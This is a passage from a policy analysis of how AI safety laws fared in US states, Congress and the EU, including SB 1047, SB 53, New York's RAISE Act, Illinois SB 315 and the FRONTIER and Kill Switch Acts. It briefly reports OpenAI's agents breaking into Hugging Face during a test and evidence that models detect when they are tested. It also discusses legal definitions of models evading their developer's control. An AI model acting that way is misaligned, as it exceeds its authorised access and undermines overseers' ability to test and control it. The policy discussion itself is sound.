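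Bores lost his primary in June, which could discourage other legislators from writing AI bills. But Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent attacking him, so it is hard to show that the attacks decided the race. Two other architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Rutinel made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign.

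The attack on Bores also hurt the attackers. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected strongly after the race, and that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Bores thought the spending had drawn more attention to AI.

In the general election, two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that she lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the other Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Republicans generally had a bad year, so AI money may have made little difference either way. Winning candidates also didn't always adopt their backers'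 views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Still, opponents of a federal law don't need to win many elections. They can stop a bill by persuading a committee chair to ignore it or 41 senators to block it. If funding grows at the same rate on both sides, opponents probably benefit more, because they only have to stop a bill. Leading the Future intends to keep spending in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, so Leicht was right that opponents would stay organised. In 2024 he said less about the possibility that they would provoke supporters to organise too. Public First formed to counter Leading the Future, and another pro-regulation group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June 2026 with a similar aim.

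### How AI bills become partisan

Leicht also argues that advocates' allies can give AI safety a party label, which makes the other party reject it. To study how AI became partisan in state legislatures, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to complete a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. About 65% of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

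Sixty-five per cent of respondents thought it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Majorities of both parties also called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself.

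The response rate was about 2%, and legislators who cared about AI were probably more likely to reply. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 17 points. The survey could also have missed a moderate difference between the parties on whether to act now.

Jacobson and colleagues combined the survey with case studies of laws in three states:

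| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to information about software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when AI reviews job interview videos | Bipartisan |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race if AI alone selects people for in-person interviews | Some Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Tests by insurers for discrimination in pricing | Party-line |
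| Colorado, 2022 | Limits on facial recognition by police and schools | Some Republicans supported it |

They identify four things that can trigger a partisan split: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who campaigns for the bill, and which existing policy area it falls into. The Idaho bill originally required proof that the software was free of racial bias. Legislators disagreed about whether bias was a problem, so the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the transparency rules. Bail insurers also helped the bill, because the software threatened their business by letting more defendants go home without bail. In Colorado, six academics supported the limits on facial recognition, while no academics had testified on the insurance bill.

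Some of the early agreement was what the study calls "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could support a notice requirement as a less burdensome alternative to stricter rules, while Democrats could support it as a first step towards them. The disagreement became clear when Illinois legislators proposed the second step. That proposal seems to have revealed existing opposition more than it created new opposition.

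The Colorado votes are evidence against the idea that an early partisan fight permanently ties AI regulation to one party. Some of the most vocal opponents of the 2021 insurance bill supported limits on facial recognition a year later. The content of a bill and the people supporting it seem to have mattered more than whether the previous AI bill had caused a partisan fight. However, these laws all predate ChatGPT, and none dealt with frontier AI. The study also excluded bills that failed, so it can't show whether an association with one party kept any of them from passing.

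### Did Biden's order turn Republicans against AI safety?

Biden's 2023 executive order is the main example of an action that might have given AI policy a lasting partisan label. One of Green-Lowe's readers expected long-term Republican opposition, but another thought Republicans opposed Biden's policies only weakly. The second reader noted that some in Congress were already supporting protection for AI whistleblowers.

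Green-Lowe's view was somewhere in between. The Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks, and were waiting to see what position the Trump administration would take. But he thought the order had been a bad trade, because it made it harder to get a law through Congress and advocates still needed one. The order required companies to report safety test results but would not have stopped them from releasing a dangerous model. A reader replied that having to report bad results gives companies a strong incentive to improve them.

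In early 2025 the evidence favoured the view that early advocacy could make laws less likely to pass. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Leicht thought AI safety was associated with Democrats closely enough for Republicans to retaliate, but too loosely for Democrats to defend it.

The order probably wasn't the main cause, though. The parties already differed over formal regulation in the survey that Jacobson and colleagues began almost two years before Biden signed the order, so the order may have widened that difference but can't have created it.

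Republican opposition has also weakened since. In 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which includes mandatory audits. Senator Ted Cruz voted for fellow Republican Josh Hawley's chatbot safety bill. Cruz's vote is weaker evidence, because Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* suggests that passing a chatbot bill could let politicians say they had acted while leaving harder issues alone.

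Newer events may now influence the party label more than Biden's order. Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI, and Democrats campaigned against the AI industry in 2026 and won. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that her party's message on AI had put voters off. Some Republicans may respond by supporting regulation, while others may come to see it as a Democratic cause. Democrats can also block a bill for partisan reasons. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, House Democrats signalled before the midterms that they would oppose GAAIA, a federal AI bill, partly because they didn't want to give Republicans a win.

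### Building institutions first

Leicht thought advocates should have used their first opportunity to build and protect AI Safety Institutes, government bodies with expertise in advanced AI. Companies have less reason to oppose an institute that imposes no duties on them. The institute can then build a reputation, so that politicians trust its recommendations when they are ready to act.

The US institute began under Biden, and few Democrats defended it after Trump took office. The government kept it but later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. After Mythos alarmed officials in 2026, Leicht told ChinaTalk that the government had overreacted because it lacked expertise and had built no capacity beforehand. He may have exaggerated, since the center existed, but by his account it had not given officials what they needed.

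This experience supports his claim that governments need experts before a crisis, but it is evidence against his claim that institutions are a safer investment than rules. A president can quickly create an office or change the purpose of one a predecessor created. To protect an office, Congress would have to pass a law, which would face the same committees and 60-vote threshold as a safety bill. Britain's institute was easier to sustain because a Labour government mostly kept its Conservative predecessor's commitments.

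Institution-building may be as partisan as regulation. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, Republicans were about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support expanding the government's capacity and expertise in AI, a gap about as large as the one over formal regulation. The parties did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, though only 45% of legislators supported this. Republicans may find a duty on companies easier to accept than a larger government office.

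The choice between institutions and rules is also less clear-cut than it seemed in 2024, because an audit law needs officials who can judge auditors, and an institute needs information that companies may not volunteer. In 2024, Leicht wanted expertise in place before advocates pushed for binding rules. By mid-2026 he supported GAAIA because implementing it would start to build the federal government's capacity to govern AI, Transformer reports.

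## Did California's failed SB 1047 help or hurt the laws that followed?

California's SB 1047 probably helped later AI laws pass sooner than they would have otherwise. In December 2024, two months after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Leicht listed it first among the failures of early AI policy. But a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter frontier AI law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois then enacted laws that reuse wording from both bills. However, no state has enacted SB 1047's central rule, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the fight over it may have encouraged the push for federal pre-emption.

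### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down promptly and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

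Wiener amended the bill several times to satisfy critics. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the chair of an Assembly committee that it would support the bill with changes. The best-known amendments came on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*:

- The state could fine developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
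- Developers had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of providing "reasonable assurance" against it.
- False safety certifications no longer carried a penalty for perjury.
- An existing agency took over the main tasks of a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

SB 1047 originally required developers to send their safety protocols to a new regulatory division. That division was dropped from the bill, so Wiener required developers to publish the protocols, with redactions, instead. Publication later became the core of SB 53.

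The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the August changes weakened the bill but made it more likely to pass the Assembly. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. But he thought there was a problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before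 acting.

The objection to SB 1047 about size probably wasn't decisive. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis, quotes a similar complaint from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that wanted the law to focus on what models can do and how people use them. Newsom still signed SB 53, so he seems to have cared more about what a law required of large developers than about which developers it covered.

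### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leading AI experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

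In June 2025 the group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group took no position on any bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". Companies would disclose more about their safety practices, outsiders would evaluate models, employees who reported dangers would have legal protection, and the government would collect reports of serious incidents. The group also argued that evidence for a policy can include predictions as well as harms that have already happened, giving the example that people can know a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode.

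The report describes developments since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. New evidence also suggested that models could often detect when they were being tested, so tests might underestimate the danger.

Until the summer of 2025, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May, according to Bennett's *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for frontier AI rules. Wiener then added requirements to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, citing the working group's recommendations. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

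That result is almost the same as the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. The Senate had already been willing to regulate frontier AI in 2024, and a year of further debate and a much weaker bill barely changed its vote. The governor did change his decision. The case is therefore poor evidence that repeated exposure to a proposal wins over legislators, but fairly good evidence that a failed bill can lead to a version that a reluctant governor will sign.

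People disagree about who deserves credit for SB 53. In the Senate analysis, Wiener's office traces the law back through the working group to the veto of SB 1047. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the working group's report and does not mention SB 1047. Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both bills, published *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), which calls the law the conclusion of "a multi-year campaign". Both sides had an interest in their version, but the dates favour the campaigners' account, because Newsom asked for the report in the same month that he had to decide on SB 1047. He might eventually have commissioned something similar anyway, since he had ordered state agencies to study AI risks in 2023, but the bill gave him a deadline and a reason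 to offer an alternative.

### What survived in SB 53

The table compares SB 1047's final text with the law as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Provision | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Survived, with a new revenue test |
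| Safety plans | A published protocol that meets a duty of reasonable care | A published framework that the developer designs and must follow | Weakened |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut a model down promptly | No requirement | Vanished |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published summary of risk assessments | Vanished |
| Audits | Every year, by an outsider | Disclosure of any outside evaluators' role | Vanished |
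| Liability | Fines of up to 10% of training compute costs, then 30%, plus damages | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for safety risks | Narrowed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |

If the computing power to train a model cost $1 billion, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because it lets the state fine a developer for failing to publish or follow its framework even if nobody gets hurt. SB 1047 no longer allowed this after the August amendments.

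The incident rules also differ in what developers must report, as well as how soon. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result of the theft, when it is too late for the report to serve as a warning. The Hugging Face hack would probably also have been hard to fit into SB 53's definition, because it apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 1047's definition covered a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested, if this increased the risk of critical harm.

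SB 53 also has a useful provision of its own, which requires large developers to regularly summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The models could include ones the public has never seen.

A requirement for yearly independent audits nearly made it into SB 53. LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models*, an August 2025 summary of the bill, still lists the requirement, but the law Newsom signed the following month does not include it.

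### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The first version looked much more like SB 1047. It used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 evidently did not stop legislators elsewhere from trying this approach.

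Governor Kathy Hochul thought New York's RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She proposed a complete rewrite. Legislators at first rejected it, then won some stronger terms, though the text still largely followed California's law, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

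SB 53 may therefore have weakened New York's law. Hochul could offer legislators a text that another Democratic governor had already signed, which made it easier for her to reject the stricter bill without appearing to oppose regulation. But without that text, she might have vetoed the bill outright.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers do not have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

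The next table is based on the bill texts. For the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it uses the 2026 rewrite, and for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it uses the version the state Senate first passed.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | New York, final | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
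| Main duties only above $500 million in revenue | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophe means over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |

Drafters reused SB 1047's specific wording as well as its general ideas. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it had occurred. The same phrase is in the New York and Illinois texts but not in SB 53. SB 1047 and the Illinois text both call for auditors to perform "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section", and both require the lead auditor to sign the report and certify its results. These provisions are now in force or about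 to be, though Illinois may have taken its wording from another bill that had copied SB 1047, such as an earlier draft of RAISE or SB 53.

The audit clause requires less in Illinois, though. In SB 1047, "this section" included the duty of reasonable care and the ban on dangerous releases. In Illinois, the section mostly requires developers to publish a framework of their own design and follow it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass the audit.

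### What did the fight cost?

Leicht expected SB 1047's opponents to be more effective the next time. They did not stop SB 53, a lighter bill, but they may have helped keep out the provisions they disliked most. Eight business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, were still on record against SB 53 in September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee.

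SB 1047 may have done more harm in Washington. In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 to 1. President Trump's order of 11 December then told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

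SB 1047 could well have contributed to this push. It showed AI companies that one state's legislature could pass rules for almost every frontier developer in the country, and only the governor's veto kept the bill from becoming law. Fighting similar bills in 50 states would be expensive, and a single federal law would make those fights unnecessary.

But the companies would have had reasons to want pre-emption even without SB 1047. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and Colorado enacted its general AI law four months before Newsom's veto. Trump's order cited Colorado's rules on algorithmic discrimination as its example of a harmful state law. This is evidence against SB 1047 being the main cause of the push for pre-emption, though the order may not show what company lobbyists were most worried about.

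As of December 2026, the push for federal pre-emption had not stopped the frontier laws. Hochul signed RAISE eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois enacted its law the following summer. The three laws are also similar, which weakens the complaint that states are creating an unworkable patchwork. If Congress eventually overrides them partly because of SB 1047, the bill's overall effect would look much worse.

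### Was SB 1047 too modest?

Nate Soares, who wants people to speak more bluntly about extinction, thought SB 1047's effect on public debate was somewhere between neutral and quite bad. He thought it implied that companies could mostly deal with the danger by filing annual safety reports, and that people who talked about AI killing everyone shouldn't be taken seriously. He also thought it might have led Ted Cruz and JD Vance to see safety advocates as people trying to regulate an ordinary young industry. Some prominent Democrats, including Newsom and Nancy Pelosi, had become more opposed to doing much.

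Soares had wanted the bill to name the extinction threat and include measures to address it. He recalled expecting that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the debate, though he admitted that hindsight might have affected his memory. Buck Shlegeris replied that a stricter bill would have been easier to attack, and that he couldn't see who would have switched from opposing to supporting it. He also thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover if it had become law.

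Later events are hard to reconcile with parts of Soares's account. Newsom signed a frontier AI law within a year, and no Republican in the Illinois House voted against SB 315. The hardening Soares describes was either temporary or applied only to stronger rules than these.

Soares's complaint about framing has more support in the bills' texts. SB 1047's opening findings warn that people could use AI to create weapons of mass destruction or launch cyberattacks. They do not mention extinction, although the bill's definition of critical harm did include serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. SB 53's findings are more direct, naming "loss of control" as a possible catastrophic risk, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The cautious wording of the first bill therefore did not prevent more direct wording in the later one.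 But SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish documents about their own safety practices, which is close to the remedy Soares thought inadequate.

### California without SB 1047

Circumstances other than SB 1047 also changed between 2024 and 2025. AI became more capable, and the working group could cite warnings from developers. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks, and the bill's sponsors argued that it would require little more of large companies than they were doing voluntarily. European rules on general-purpose AI also began to apply in August 2025, so the biggest developers had to prepare similar documents anyway. A disclosure law was therefore much easier for companies to accept than it would have been two years earlier.

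Company positions also shifted. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by 2026 it and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. SB 1047 may partly explain this change, since a company that has just escaped a strict law has good reason to support a milder one. Companies may also have wanted the states to agree on one set of rules while Congress was doing nothing.

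Without SB 1047, at least one large state would probably still have passed a disclosure law by the end of 2026, given the hack and the attention AI received in that year's elections. It is much less likely that California would have had one by September 2025, because few voters were thinking about AI then, no comparable incident had occurred, and Newsom would have had less reason to commission the report. A reasonable guess is that SB 1047 brought the first state law forward by about a year, which is a substantial gain for anyone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

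SB 1047 did less to advance its own central policy, a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Legislatures in California and New York both passed such a ban, but neither governor accepted it. Advocates who mainly wanted companies to disclose their safety practices could consider SB 1047 a success even though it failed, while those who wanted the state to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market have gained little so far.

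One case can't show how much early bills help in general. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, so the three state laws are not independent successes. Illinois had no earlier fight on the scale of SB 1047, and it passed an audit requirement almost unanimously, while California dropped its own. Leicht's theory would predict this difference. But Illinois also acted ten months after California, had two laws to copy and OpenAI's support, and is home to far fewer AI companies.

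Looking only at New York and Illinois would also overstate how much California's example helped. Doug Fiefia's Utah bill came after both SB 1047 and SB 53, and he still had to withdraw it.

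## Which existing AI proposals were taken up when attention surged?

SB 1047 influenced later state laws partly because drafters in New York and Illinois could reuse its wording. Those drafters had months to work. When attention to AI rises suddenly, legislators have less time to write something new, so existing drafts should have a bigger advantage. Attention rose suddenly in Europe after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in the United States in the second half of 2026.

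In both cases, most of the proposals that got furthest were older than the surge. But legislators can take up a proposal, for example by endorsing it or adding it to a larger bill, without enacting it. By 5 December 2026, the American surge had not produced a federal law on the safety of frontier models. Congress had enacted a law that makes data centres easier to build and was close to enacting tighter controls on chip exports.

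### Europe after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI systems by the use their makers intended. Software for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, so its provider would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a company could sell one without taking on these duties.

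In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, the group that later commissioned the superintelligence poll, asked the Commission to cover general-purpose systems. That November Slovenia, which was chairing talks among the member governments, added an article that mostly left these systems outside the Act. France chaired the talks next, and in May 2022 it proposed that providers meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers might use their systems in high-risk ways. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves.

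OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, EU governments adopted a common position that covered general-purpose systems but left the details to a later act. They had been negotiating the text for months, so ChatGPT can't have been the reason for it.

The European Parliament wrote its version during the surge. In June 2023 it voted 499 to 28 for much more specific duties, including a requirement to assess and reduce foreseeable risks from "foundation models". That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a promising French developer, had been founded since France chaired the talks. In December, negotiators agreed to keep binding rules but apply the strictest ones only to the most capable models.

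| Part of the final law | When it entered the debate |
|---|---|
| Coverage of general-purpose AI | Advocates asked for it in 2021, and governments agreed in 2022 |
| Information for businesses that build on a model | Governments' 2022 text, expanded later |
| Public summary of training data | Parliament, 2023 |
| Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations | Parliament and the final negotiations, 2023 |

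Early advocates got their subject into the Act before ChatGPT, but the strictest duties resulted from the surge in attention. It is harder to say how much difference the early work made, because the Act was still unfinished when ChatGPT appeared, and Parliament could probably have added foundation models in 2023 even if nobody had asked in 2021. The position governments took in 2022 may have helped in the last months, because the three governments that wanted codes of conduct were retreating from a text they had already approved.

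It was probably more important than either that the AI Act was still open to amendment. If the EU had finished it in 2022, the Commission would have had to make a new proposal to cover ChatGPT, which might have taken several more years.

### The American surge

The United States had no comparable bill halfway through Congress when attention rose in 2026. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
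|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Early September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic and warns that AI could kill everyone within a decade |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agree |
| 14 September | President Trump dismisses the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax" |
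| 29 September | Trump and company leaders sign a voluntary safety accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

The resignation seems to have affected Congress more quickly than the hack did. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals that week. Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, and Democrat Ro Khanna called for a federal agency like those for aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it.

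The House had one week left before a recess lasting until after the election, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. A group of 107 Democrats asked him to cancel the recess and vote on safeguards, but the House left without passing any.

Trump changed his approach about two weeks after the "hoax" post. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes an accord under which companies that train frontier models should have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee that receives the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes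 a line suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually.

Outside audits were an old proposal by then. CAIP had put them in its 2025 bill, and Illinois had enacted them in July. The White House had been harder to persuade. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials distrusted the likely auditors because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". The president's endorsement therefore makes audits more acceptable to Republicans. It has less practical effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators, and nobody can penalise a company that stops.

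Lau and colleagues report that the November election gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. The new members take office in January, so the election added no votes for the bills before Congress in November and December.

### Where the FRONTIER Act came from

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal safety bill of the surge. Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Crowell & Moring date it to June, but that was when the sponsors published the Great American AI Act (GAAIA), the 269-page draft it came from. They published that draft, which included their plans for frontier safety rules, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the hack.

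The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers, defined as those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue, would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety plans. Very large developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months.

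Much of this has recognisable sources in California:

| FRONTIER Act provision | Earlier text | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents within 72 hours | SB 1047, 2024 | Same deadline, with the "reasonable belief" wording that New York and Illinois also reused |
| Lead auditor signs the yearly audit and certifies its results | SB 1047, 2024 | Nearly the same |
| Definition of catastrophe | SB 53, 2025 | Same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage |
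| Grounds for revoking a verifier's licence | SB 813, 2025 | Several nearly word for word |

The verifiers in the federal bill come from SB 813, a bill by the California state senator Jerry McNerney. In its first version, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been optional, but a developer could have used it as a defence if sued over an injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an official analysis, lists five reasons the attorney general could withdraw approval, all of which have counterparts in the federal bill. For example, both texts cover a verifier whose plan is "materially misleading or inaccurate" and one whose methods new technology has made obsolete.

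California later rewrote that part of SB 813. The amended text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* refers instead to problems such as conflicts of interest, weak cybersecurity and poor documentation. The federal drafters therefore seem to have worked from the 2025 version, or from a document copied into both bills.

The most likely link is Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act and says it "developed and championed" the verification model. This and the shared wording are much better evidence of influence than the resemblance between CAIP's bill and later audit proposals. Fathom also had an interest in the result. It told California's legislature that it was one of only a handful of groups qualified to do the certifying.

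The underlying idea goes back to 2019, when Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators to compete in overseeing AI. The idea took about six years to become a state bill and another year to reach Congress, the kind of slow progress Kingdon described. If Fathom had begun in July 2026, the sponsors could still have written an audit bill, but probably not one with a worked-out licensing system.

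SB 813 became law during the surge. By August 2026, the bill's private bodies were called independent verification organisations, as in the federal bill, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Newsom signed it on 9 September, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The law still doesn't require developers to get an audit, though having one can reduce their legal liability. Nine days after signing it, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out parts of it about a year early, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports. The surge probably did more to speed up the law's implementation than to get it passed, since the bill had already been in the legislature for almost a year and a half.

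The federal version would improve on SB 53 by requiring developers to report a theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody got hurt, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack. But its verification requirement would take effect slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and developers would have up to a year to hire one after the department licensed the first verifier with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the department used all its time, very large developers might not have to hire a verifier until the second half of 2028.

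### A kill switch drafted before the hack

Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A draft of the bill already existed before the disclosure, although the bill looks like a response and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) presented it in that context. The drafting stamp on the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is from 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. SB 1047 had also included a shutdown requirement in 2024.

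The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules for the shutdown requirement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost the company up to $20 million a day.

The bill that got the most publicity from the hack might not have applied to it. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that happen during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, using a model that the company had not released.

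Proposals written before a crisis have this weakness because their drafters have to guess what will go wrong, but it is fairly easy to fix. A sponsor with a finished bill can delete an exception in an afternoon, while someone starting from nothing would have to settle the penalties, the thresholds and which department is in charge. Lieu makes a similar argument for the bill itself, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure".

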